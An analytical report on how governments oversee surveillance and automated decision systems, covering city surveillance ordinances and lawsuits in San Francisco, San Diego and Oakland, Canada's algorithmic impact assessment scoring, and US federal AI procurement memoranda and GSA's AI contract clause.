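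The activists appealed, but the Board passed its policy on private cameras while the appeal was pending. In *Williams v. City of San Francisco* (2023), the California Court of Appeal dismissed the case as moot because the activists had asked only for a declaration and a court order against future use, and the police now had permission. The court did not decide whether the use in 2020 was lawful. A city that faces a similar claim can therefore end it by approving the technology after using it, at least if the plaintiffs don't seek compensation.

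A second San Francisco case concerns the backlog. Secure Justice, a nonprofit that campaigns for civilian control of surveillance, wrote to the police in June 2023 about their missing policies and sued the city in July 2024. It alleges, among other things, that the police used unapproved technology, evaded the rules by using other agencies' equipment, and breached the face recognition ban. The case was ongoing in autumn 2025.

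In San Diego, the dispute is about what counts as an emergency. Shortly before the Pride parade in July 2024, the police put up extra streetlight cameras with plate readers, citing a rise in hate crimes. Critics said the police were using the ordinance's emergency exception to avoid a vote, and that an annual event can't be an emergency. Three residents sued that December over cameras at Pride and Comic-Con, according to KPBS's *Lawsuit alleges San Diego's use of surveillance tech violates trust ordinance* (2024). Both events had ended months earlier, so a ruling could affect only later years.

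Another San Diego lawsuit relies on the California Constitution rather than the ordinance. In September 2026 the local branch of the ACLU sued on behalf of the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA), asking a state judge to find the city's plate readers unconstitutional, according to Daylight San Diego's *ACLU and PANA sue to end Flock surveillance in San Diego* (2026). A claim under the ordinance can challenge a missing approval or a breach of the approved terms, so plaintiffs who want to end the use of a technology that the council has approved need a different law.

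Secure Justice sued Oakland in 2021, partly under the city's ordinance, and the city settled in 2024. In November 2025 the group sued again, alleging that police had broken the settlement's rules on plate readers since the first day they applied, and had misled the council by describing a gunshot detection system as available from only one supplier. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* mostly gives the plaintiff's account, and the city had not yet responded publicly. If police did mislead the council, that exposes a weakness in any approval system, because the council depends on the department for much of what it knows about a purchase.

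San Francisco may now make such lawsuits harder to bring. In September 2025 Dorsey proposed to abolish the rule that lets winning plaintiffs recover their legal fees. He argued that the rule had encouraged baseless cases and cost taxpayers hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also objected that Secure Justice's director, Brian Hofer, had helped write a law that the group could now profit from. The bill was still pending in 2026.

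The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that helped bring the 2020 case, opposes the bill. It argues that officials rarely have the resources or the will to police their colleagues, and that most residents can't sue unless a lawyer expects to be paid for the case. It says, for example, that San Francisco's police knowingly ignored a state law on military equipment that had no enforcement mechanism.

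Dorsey's complaint about cost is reasonable, since even a case the city wins takes up its lawyers' time. But a rule that awards fees only to winning plaintiffs gives lawyers little reason to bring hopeless cases, and the audit supports EFF's central point that nobody else was enforcing much of the ordinance. If the Board removes the fees, it will need to give some office the staff and authority to enforce it.

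### Does approval legitimise surveillance?

Abolitionist critics, who want to end police surveillance rather than regulate it, object to the approval process itself. They argue that it shifts debate from whether police should have a technology to retention periods and audit logs, so opponents spend their time editing policies. They also argue that once the council approves a technology, police can describe it as democratically approved, which makes it harder to remove.

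Some of the evidence fits this account. San Francisco's Board has apparently never refused a request, and its approval of private camera access ended the lawsuit over earlier use. San Diego revived a discredited camera network with the council's consent. Rebecca Gerny of the East Bay Sanctuary Covenant, an immigrant support group, told the February panel that contractual safeguards won't stop the federal government from getting plate reader data if it wants it. If she is right, an approval with careful conditions may reassure residents without protecting them, and the only reliable safeguard is not to collect the data.

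Supporters of the ordinances can reply that police acquired plenty of surveillance technology before any council voted on it. Fidler notes that police usually handle purchasing internally, and that federal programmes that supply equipment often bypass local politicians. Where a council has no vote, police usually buy what they want with less public knowledge. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* calls San Francisco's law a success because supervisors receive regular reports and the public can see who is watching. Critics benefit too, because the ordinance makes the city publish the list of 26 technologies that police use without an approved policy.

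This is a good defence of disclosure, but New York's law requires disclosure without a council vote. To justify the vote, supporters need cases in which councils changed or ended a use of surveillance. The limits on private cameras in San Francisco are one case, and San Diego's reversal is another. San Diego's council gave up cameras it had approved three years before, which suggests that approval doesn't always entrench a technology.

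## How do algorithmic impact assessments work, and are they done?

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to a kind of decision, whatever the technology, and relies mainly on a questionnaire that a department answers about its own system. It therefore covers many products, such as benefits software, that surveillance ordinances would miss because they apply to a kind of equipment. But while those ordinances leave approval to an elected council, the directive requires someone outside the department to agree before a system starts only at the highest level of risk.

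### Which decisions the directive covers

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions for the directive to apply. The user must be a federal department, a category that covers about 97 institutions. The department must have developed, bought or significantly modified the system after 1 April 2020. The system must play a part in an administrative decision, replace or assist human judgement, and be in production, meaning it affects real people or businesses.

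The conditions about decisions and judgement are broad. A system that gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of the applicant's file can fall under the directive, even if the officer always makes the final decision. The system doesn't have to use AI either. The directive covers software that estimates the probability of fraud and tools that screen résumés for government jobs. It doesn't cover a spam filter, or a program that applies an age limit written into a regulation, because applying the limit takes no judgement. It covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer, but not one that directs the public to government websites.

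The directive applies only to federal departments. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is exempt because of the law that created it. Exempting this one agency leaves a large gap because it deals with most adults in the country. National security systems are also exempt, although the government encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they safely can. A department that can't meet a particular requirement may ask a central technology review board for an exception.

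### Who answers the questionnaire, and when

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, is normally responsible for the assessment. The Government of Canada recommends using a team with several kinds of expertise, and tells the team to consult the department's lawyers, privacy officials and diversity specialists.

The team should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, so that the results can influence the project, and again shortly before launch, to check that the answers describe the system the department actually built. The department must then publish the final results in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data.

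None of these deadlines depends on a purchase. The government exempts research and test environments to avoid burdening researchers or discouraging exploration. But a small pilot counts as production if its outputs contribute to decisions about even a few real clients. In this respect Canada is stricter than San Francisco, where the police can now pilot a new technology on the public for a year before submitting a policy.

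The department does have one duty before it develops or buys a system, which is to consult its lawyers at the concept stage, partly to find out whether trade secrets or licence terms would prevent it from testing the product. The timing is useful because the contract terms are not yet settled. But the lawyers give advice rather than approval, and they work for the department that wants the system.

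### How the score works

The current questionnaire asks about risks and about mitigation, the steps a department takes to manage them. Each answer carries points.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk (raw impact score)** | **65** | **169** |
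| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** |

The points for risk add up to the raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. With R for the raw score, M for the mitigation score and S for the final score, which the form calls the "current score":

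- S = R, if M is below 61.6 (80% of 77)
- S = 0.85 × R, if M is 61.6 or more

Points are whole numbers, so a department needs at least 62 to get the deduction. The final score as a percentage of 169 determines the level. Level I, the lowest, covers scores up to 25%, level II (moderate) up to 50%, level III (high) up to 75%, and level IV (very high) anything above that.

The deduction matters most when a score is just above the boundary between two levels. Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at level III. With 62 points for mitigation, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to level II. Under the 2023 text of the directive, that drop removed the requirements that a human make the final decision and that the deputy head, the department's top civil servant, approve the system.

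Rewarding precautions is reasonable, because a well-managed system should do less harm. But many of the mitigation points are for records and consultations, which don't make a wrong refusal any less serious for the person who receives it, so a department that accumulates these weaker safeguards can lose a stronger one.

The instructions for unknown answers are harder to defend. A team that doesn't know the answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a precaution it can't confirm, but on risk questions it gives the lowest score to a possible harm that the team hasn't investigated. Giving unknown risks the highest score would give the team a reason to investigate them.

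### A worked example: the pay assistant

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), which administers federal pay, has a large backlog of unresolved pay cases, many of them connected with its troubled Phoenix payroll system. PSPC designed an AI assistant that reads an employee's account, compares it with official procedures and recommends steps to the staff who close the cases. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* describes a prototype at the design stage, running on synthetic data that imitated cases more than a year old.

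PSPC used an older version of the questionnaire, which had maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, according to the Government of Canada. The 80% rule and the levels were the same.

The assistant's raw score was 54, with 31 points from questions about data. It received four points each for using personal information, drawing on several sources, taking data from a connected device, linking to other IT systems and analysing images or video. Questions about impact added 15 points, including four because the system would make assessments that require judgement. Questions about the project added the other eight, with three because it was under intense public scrutiny, three because its clients were particularly vulnerable and two because it needed new policy authority. The assistant scored no points for its algorithm, which the team said was neither secret nor difficult to explain.

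For mitigation the team claimed 37 points out of 46, when the threshold was 36.8. It therefore qualified for the deduction with nothing to spare:

- 54 × 0.85 = 45.9, which the form rounds to 46
- 46 ÷ 126 = 37%, which is level II

Without the deduction the score would have been 43%, still level II, so the narrow pass made no practical difference in this case.

The individual answers can reveal a missing safeguard that the total hides. PSPC answered no when asked whether it had planned or established a recourse process for clients who want to challenge a decision. The Treasury Board of Canada's 2023 directive required departments to offer any recourse that applied. PSPC may have meant only that existing complaint procedures would be enough, but it still earned the full deduction because enough of its other answers counted toward it.

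PSPC also rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", worth one point, although the system deals with their pay. In its explanation, PSPC discussed the savings from a more efficient service and said little about what a wrong recommendation might cost an employee. The rating is partly excusable because the prototype used synthetic data and couldn't underpay anyone, but it would be hard to justify for a live system. Three more points would still have left the assistant well within level II. This makes the result fairly resistant to one mistaken answer, but it also means that a single serious harm may not raise the level.

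In a more recent case, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) used the new questionnaire to assess a model that helps process study permit extensions, and published the assessment in November 2025. The model can find that an applicant meets the eligibility rules or pass the file to an officer, but it can't refuse anyone. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) gives a raw score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69. The mitigation score is 90% of the current maximum, so the deduction lowers the raw score to 49.3, or 29% of 169. That is again level II, as it would have been without the deduction.

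By contrast, an earlier assessment by IRCC (2023) had a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35, apparently two points below the rule's threshold, so its final score stayed at 52.

Readers can't directly compare raw scores from different versions of the questionnaire. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that manages employment insurance work, a raw score of 30 produced level I. The government's results for another employment insurance tool show a raw score of 27 but a higher level, II, probably because an earlier questionnaire had a lower maximum. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials who maintain the questionnaire regard it as a work in progress. Revising it is sensible, but a score is hard to interpret unless the department also states the maximum.

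### What each level requires

The level determines what the department must do before and after launch. The table lists the main duties in the directive's 2023 text. The government has since revised that text, so the table is a guide to how the duties increase with the level, not to their exact current wording.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
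| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Explanation | General, for common results | Individual, after a refusal or regulatory action | Individual, after a refusal or regulatory action | Individual, after a refusal or regulatory action |
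| Analysis of effects by gender and other identity factors | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Plan for system failure | None | None | Required | Required |

At every level, a department must also develop ways to test for unintended bias before launch and to monitor outcomes afterwards. It must validate its data and carry out a security assessment.

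The largest step is from level II to level III, where a human has to make the final decision. PSPC's assistant and IRCC's study permit model are both at level II, so the directive's 2023 text would have let them work without direct human involvement. Both departments still left the final decision to their staff, though level II did not require it, and either could later change that without breaking the rule on human involvement.

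The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed stronger requirements for the lower impact levels. Even a level I system would need a public notice, trained staff and the assistant deputy minister's approval. At levels I and II, humans would have to be involved in quality assurance and able to override the system. Departments could no longer publish technical specifications in an academic journal instead of obtaining an expert review. But the proposal would also drop the existing duty to release government-owned source code.

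Peer review starts at impact level II. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the department chooses and vets the reviewers, who should have at least five years of relevant experience and can come from universities, companies, advocacy groups or other parts of government. The Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers first check the department's answers against its documents and confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that affects the assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with it.

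The guide recommends reviewers from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. But the department can reject the reviewers' recommendations and give its reasons, which it need only consider publishing. It can also publish a plain-language summary instead of the full review. In a typical case, IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, the data science team at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, checked IRCC's assessment and the quality of its model. This is real scrutiny from outside the department, though both bodies belong to the same government.

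### What a department must redo when a system changes

A department must treat a significant change to an existing system much like a new system. The Government of Canada gives four examples: better analytical capabilities, a different group of clients, use for a related service, and use for a different service, including by another department that borrows the system. Each requires an updated assessment, which shows whether additional requirements now apply to the system. The department may also have to revise its privacy and security assessments and its legal advice.

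Routine maintenance, security patches and a move to another host don't require this. Retraining a model on newer data doesn't either, provided that its capabilities and functioning don't change significantly. This last exemption is the riskiest, because a retrained model can keep the same overall accuracy but start to flag different people. A department that looks only at accuracy would conclude that nothing significant had changed. To notice the difference, it would need to compare results for different groups before and after retraining.

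Departments must also review their assessments on a schedule, but they choose the interval. The government suggests more frequent reviews for level III and IV systems, services with many clients, and conditions that change quickly.

These rules are stronger than San Diego's annual list of changes to its surveillance technology because a change triggers them. But they still depend on the department to notice the change and call it significant. A department that expands a tool in small steps could decide at each step that no reassessment is necessary, and end up with a system very different from the one it assessed.

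### How many departments comply?

Departments were still publishing assessments in 2026. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026), for example, covers a tool that summarises disability benefit claims. It is much harder to say what share of the systems that need an assessment have one.

The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a register of more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. Dividing the number of published assessments by 400 would give a misleading compliance rate, because the register and the directive that requires assessments don't cover the same systems. The register includes early research and systems still in development, which don't need a published assessment yet, and it can include AI that has nothing to do with decisions about people. The directive also covers software that isn't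 AI, and it applies to more than twice as many institutions as contributed to the register.

The two lists are also not independent, because the Government of Canada assembled the register partly from published assessments, along with answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests. A system that a department never disclosed in any of these ways could be missing from both lists, and comparing them would then make compliance look better than it is.

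Independent research can help find such systems. Before the official register existed, Joanna Redden of Western University built a database that showed hundreds of uses of AI in the federal government, according to Global News. The database is better evidence of how widely departments use AI than of how many broke the directive, because a researcher would still have to establish which systems support administrative decisions and are in production.

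The law professor Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that assessments are meant to be available on the portal "(and some are)", and she suggests that the register link to them. These links would be easy to add, and they would be more useful if departments had to explain why any were missing. Readers could then tell an exempt system from one whose department has not done the assessment. Officials consulted the public on the register's next version between January and March 2026 and planned to report the results that autumn, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

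The Canadian government's own reviews suggest that it has had trouble with late and unverified assessments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended that departments publish their assessments before systems go into production, and that peer reviews take place before deployment. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set a goal to "increase and verify departmental compliance". It proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch, and that the Secretariat publish an annual overview.

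These proposals imply that in 2024 the Secretariat wanted better information than it had, though they don't measure non-compliance. The government probably adopted the summary in some form, because the questionnaire's current instructions cite a reporting duty with the same subsection number as the proposal. An annual overview could reveal more than the portal does, particularly if it named systems that had started without an assessment.

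Outsiders have difficulty telling whether an assessment was published late. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows that IRCC released its study permit assessment on 12 November 2025 and that the record changed on 31 March 2026. To know whether the release was early enough, a reader also needs to know when the model began handling real applications. The March change doesn't establish that IRCC reassessed the model, since a department might modify a record only to correct its description.

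It is equally hard to credit the questionnaire with changing or stopping a project. IRCC's study permit model builds on an automation project that the department had discontinued, according to Immigration News Canada, which gives no reason for the decision. The department might have found a risk, a technical problem, or a conflict with a change in student immigration policy. The model cannot refuse applicants, which is an important protection, but IRCC could have chosen that limit before anyone opened the questionnaire. If departments published their first assessment as well as their final one, readers could see which answers and safeguards changed.

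### The European Union, the UK and Australia

The EU's AI Act similarly requires public bodies to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use most kinds of high-risk AI, including systems that help decide who receives public benefits. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it, so there is no completion rate to compare with Canada's yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the relevant category of high-risk systems.

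Some public bodies may have until August 2030. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which analysed the changes before they were final, reported that deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities use. The digital rights network EDRi welcomes the decision to keep the assessments despite pressure to weaken or remove them. But its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that the final text lets organisations refer to their existing data protection assessments, which could become a shortcut. The concern is plausible, because a benefits system can protect personal data and still refuse eligible people.

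The UK relies on disclosure. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish descriptions of certain algorithmic tools. Unlike Canada's system, it doesn't use that information to assign a risk level or require approval at higher levels. Australia's federal policy on government AI, updated to a second version in December 2025, is closer to the Canadian model because it requires agencies to assess the impact of certain uses.

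### Do agencies mark their own work?

The main criticism of algorithmic impact assessments is that the agency that wants the system also judges its risk. Departments completing Canada's questionnaire have an incentive to understate that risk, because a lower level means fewer duties and, at the upper levels, easier approval. Many questions, such as how serious an effect will be on someone's health or finances, have no objectively correct answer, and the team closest to the project is likely to answer them optimistically.

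The directive relies mainly on peer review to catch wrong ratings, and it sensibly has reviewers check the impact level first, but level I systems don't need peer review. A department that underestimates a system's risk enough to rate it level I therefore also avoids the reviewers who might have corrected the mistake. The employment insurance tool with a score of 30 needed no peer review and no public notice. Its rating may well be right, but no outside expert had to check it. The Secretariat could review a random sample of level I assessments, which would cost much less than peer reviewing all of them and would still discourage careless answers.

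Defenders of the directive can reply that publication makes self-assessment less dangerous, because outsiders can read the answers and object. Some evidence supports this. An Immigration News Canada article used IRCC's assessment to tell applicants what the study permit model does, which data it uses and what it can't decide. It also reports that IRCC published the results while still completing a privacy assessment for its international student programme. Applicants and their lawyers could use this information in a complaint or a legal challenge.

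PSPC's assessment is useful in the same way. It shows the points for each answer, so a reader can add them up and find that data contributed more than twice as many points as impact. A reader can also question PSPC's claim that the assistant had cut handling time for backlog cases by 22%, because PSPC states elsewhere in the form that the tool was running on synthetic data. There may be a good explanation, but readers can ask for one only because the department published the form.

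Publication has limits even when a department follows the requirements. According to IRCC's 2023 assessment, the system's rules may be withheld from the public to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Secrecy is reasonable if applicants could use the rules to hide fraud, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the rules are fair. The department also publishes the final results only after it has designed and built the system, or paid someone else to do so. An objection then can still delay the launch, but the department has much less reason to abandon the project than it had before the purchase.

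The reply is weakest for departments that never complete an assessment, because readers can't challenge a missing form for a system they have never heard of. Those cases have to come to light through the Secretariat's own checks, researchers such as Redden, or someone affected by the system.

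## What must a US federal agency do before it acquires AI?

Officials inside the executive branch approve a US federal agency's contracts to buy AI, without a vote by any elected body. Congress sets the agency's budget and can question its choices. The officials work under a 2014 statute on information technology and several OMB memoranda. Since October 2026, some of them have also had to use a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies buy through.

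### Who can say no?

Only a contracting officer can sign a contract for the agency, except for small card purchases. The officer can refuse to sign if, for example, the competition was unfair, the price is unreasonable or a required clause is missing. To judge whether the AI is accurate or fair, the officer normally relies on technical staff and the office that wants the product.

Under the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014, a major civilian agency may not enter into an IT contract unless its chief information officer, who runs the agency's IT, has reviewed and approved it. The officer can give approval through an internal board, and can delegate approval of smaller purchases to a direct subordinate. This is the nearest federal equivalent to a council vote, because someone outside the requesting team must approve the contract before it is signed. But Congress wrote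 the law to control IT spending, and it doesn't require the officer to assess effects on the public.

The chief AI officer deals more directly with those effects but has less power over the purchase. OMB's memorandum on using AI, M-25-21, requires every agency to have one. This officer oversees compliance with the safeguards for high-impact AI and can classify a use as high-impact at any time. Neither that memorandum nor its companion on buying AI, M-25-22, gives the officer a general veto over purchases.

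The chief AI officer must also promote AI within the agency. According to MeriTalk, a fact sheet on the 2025 guidance described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An agency may give the job to its chief information officer, in which case one person approves the purchase, encourages adoption and oversees the safeguards.

Before a high-impact use begins, another official must sign to accept the risk. OMB wants this done at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the programme's results. That person probably understands the work best, but also has a strong reason to launch. An independent reviewer must comment first, but the reviewer works for the same agency and can't block the decision.

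### Which AI the memoranda cover

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts from that date. M-25-21 also covers AI that agencies build themselves. Both replaced memoranda from the Biden administration. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the new memoranda kept chief AI officers, agency governance boards and public inventories of AI uses. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of its contract clause, still used M-25-22's definition of American AI.

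OMB's buying rules exclude any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it. An agency has to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. An ordinary word processor that corrects grammar would probably be exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI would not.

The exemption spares agencies from reviewing every office program, but a supplier can later add an agent to an exempt product. M-25-21 might still apply to the new feature, because it governs AI functions rather than whole products. If staff used the feature to decide loan applications, that use would arguably be high-impact, however the agency bought the software. It isn't certain that M-25-21 would apply, though, because its definition of an AI system repeats the exemption.

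M-25-22 also does not cover AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work for the government. For instance, a consultant could use a chatbot to write a report without bringing the contract under the memorandum. OMB tells agencies to consider whether their solicitations should require suppliers to disclose such use.

Neither memorandum applies to AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes weapons, intelligence and military command systems but not routine payroll or personnel software. Other policies govern AI in these systems, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense must still follow both memoranda for much of its administrative AI, though it doesn't have to list individual uses in a public inventory. Intelligence agencies are exempt from M-25-22 and from the high-impact safeguards in M-25-21.

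The table shows when the main duties in the two memoranda arise and which of them are firm.

| Stage | Agencies must | Agencies should, or should consider |
|---|---|---|
| Before award | Involve officials with different expertise; list likely risks; test proposals as far as practicable; secure terms on data, privacy, testing and changing supplier | Seek realistic demonstrations; require notice of new AI features; set performance standards for new versions |
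| Before use | Obtain a security authorisation; for high-impact AI, also test it, complete an impact assessment and have an official accept the risk | Consult the public, for example through hearings or usability tests |
| After delivery | Monitor the system; stop high-impact uses that don't comply | Evaluate whether the system is worth its cost; set criteria for retiring it |

### What goes into the contract

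Suppose an agency wants an AI agent that reads applications for federal housing loans and recommends which to approve. M-25-21 presumes that AI used to decide such applications is high-impact. When practicable, the agency must disclose in the solicitation that the planned use is presumed high-impact. It must also tell bidders what documentation they will have to supply, such as the information it needs for the impact assessment. The agency can then reject a bidder that won't provide this documentation while it still has other bids.

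Agencies may also use AI to compare the bids. As of October 2026, no federal acquisition rule covered this use, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

The contract must let the agency evaluate the product regularly after the award. M-25-22 tells the agency to use its own test data, which should resemble real applications and be inaccessible to the supplier, who could otherwise tune the product to pass the test. M-25-21 is less strict. It lets an agency that can't inspect a model give its evaluation data to the supplier and receive the results. It also lets the agency query the system and observe the outputs, which is better here because the agency can keep the correct answers from the supplier.

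Under M-25-22, contracts must permanently ban suppliers from using an agency's non-public data, or the system's outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without explicit consent. Contracts must also reduce the cost of changing suppliers, for example by letting the agency take its data and models elsewhere.

The terms that matter most for a changing product are optional. OMB encourages agencies to require that each new version meet performance standards before release, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one fails. It tells them only to "consider, where relevant" requiring notice before a supplier adds AI features. The loan agency could therefore include every mandatory term and still learn about a new AI feature from its own staff rather than from the supplier.

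### Before high-impact AI goes live

The two memoranda describe high-impact AI slightly differently. M-25-21 requires the AI's output to be "a principal basis" for a significant decision, while a footnote in M-25-22 uses the phrase "the primary basis". If loan officers weigh the agent's recommendation alongside a credit report, each could be a principal basis, but only one could be the primary basis. The footnote refers to M-25-21 for the definition, so the broader wording should apply. A use that meets the definition is high-impact even if a human stays in charge.

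M-25-21 lists 15 kinds of AI use that agencies must presume are high-impact. The list includes detecting fraud in government services, assessing the risks of foreign nationals who apply to enter the country, screening applicants for federal jobs, and tracking private vehicles over time for law enforcement. An official who concludes that a particular use isn't high-impact must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

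The impact assessment must cover the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs. It must also explain how the agency will reassess the system after a significant modification. OMB's definition of a significant modification includes a major change in the purpose or context of use, so giving the loan agent a new job could require a reassessment even if the software stayed the same.

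Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the US assessment has no score, so an agency can't reduce its duties by collecting points for consultations and paperwork. But M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to publish their assessments, so outsiders can't check an agency's answers as they can for Canada's pay assistant.

The other safeguards are monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a way for people to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Several are qualified. For example, agencies must offer timely human review and a chance to appeal only "when appropriate". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following all these practices.

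A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must confirm each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary. These are good controls, but the exception is broad because an agency under pressure could describe many delays as unacceptable obstacles.

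Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt out where possible. The agency must still apply the normal safeguards where practicable. OMB sets no maximum length or number of participants, so a pilot of the loan agent could affect real applicants for months before anyone completed an impact assessment.

### Language models and commercial products

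An executive order of July 2025 tells agencies to buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents, only if it follows "unbiased AI principles", which call for truthful answers and ideological neutrality. OMB memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, explains how agencies should put those principles into contracts. Unlike the high-impact safeguards, which depend on how an agency uses AI, this condition depends on the kind of model.

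Another OMB memorandum, M-26-12, encourages agencies to buy commercial products. These are often quicker to buy than custom systems, and other customers may already have found their faults. But a supplier with many customers has less reason to change its product or standard terms for one agency. A commercial product in which AI is a minor feature may also qualify for M-25-22's exemption.

### How GSA's contract clause took shape

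GSA's clause binds the supplier directly, whereas the memoranda are instructions to agencies about what to ask for. GSA released the first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 for its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts from which agencies order commercial goods and services. It covered all AI capabilities, including simple scoring tools.

The most disputed part of the draft concerned how the government could use the AI. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026) warned that suppliers would have to give the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" use. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had recently argued in public over using Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* treats that dispute as background to the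 draft.

GSA published a second draft on 17 June. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes it as a significant revision that applied only where a language model would process government data. It also pulled back from the licence for any lawful purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It protected trade secrets and gave suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a breach before the government ended a contract for cause.

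After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation. This is an authorised departure from its acquisition regulation that applies to many contracts before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers had to use the text in new solicitations from 19 October, but they can decide whether to add such changes to existing contracts (GSA, 2026). The deviation applies to GSA's own contracting, so an agency that buys AI through a separate contract doesn't automatically get the clause.

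A class deviation let GSA act within months, so GSA could also weaken or withdraw the clause fairly quickly. The deviation remains in effect until GSA rescinds it or puts it into the regulation, and formal rulemaking will include another round of public comments.

### What the final clause requires

The clause covers purchases of language models, chatbots, AI agents and similar products if the language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It explicitly includes document and productivity tools, some of which would be exempt from M-25-22 as common commercial products. But it no longer covers a program that scores applicants with older statistical methods, even if the score decides whether they get a loan. The clause also does not apply when only the contractor uses the language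 model, on its internal systems.

A supplier must report a material change within seven calendar days if it makes outputs significantly more biased, weakens safety guardrails, or reduces performance or truthfulness. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, so the notice isn't an advance warning. If a supplier updated the loan agent on 1 March and discovered on 20 March that it had become more biased, the agency might not hear until 27 March, after almost four weeks of worse recommendations.

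The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and what negative effects the supplier found. These details are more useful than an announcement of a new version because the agency can test for the reported problems itself. GSA's notice is mandatory, but it can come after the change. M-25-22 provides for notice of new features before release, but that notice is optional.

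Agencies get more warning when a supplier replaces a model. The supplier must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The loan agency could then give both models the same past applications and compare their recommendations. But if another company controls the underlying model and retires it, the supplier need only notify the agency within five business days and do its best to provide the replacement once it is available. This is fair to the supplier, but it gives the agency less protection from a sudden change.

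The government can run its own automated tests on the system as its staff actually use it, and the supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools. These tests are valuable because a model that does well in a supplier's demonstration may behave differently once it is connected to agency files.

The government can also suspend use of a model at any time. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that this gives officials more freedom than the June draft, which allowed suspension until the supplier satisfactorily addressed performance problems. If the government ends an order for cause, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order's value.

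For agents, the clause requires a summary of recorded intermediate actions, the sources the agents retrieved and which human reviewers had access. If the loan agent rejected someone after reading the wrong file, the summary could show the mistake. But the duty applies only to steps that the system already records. The clause also includes a warning that the summary is not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

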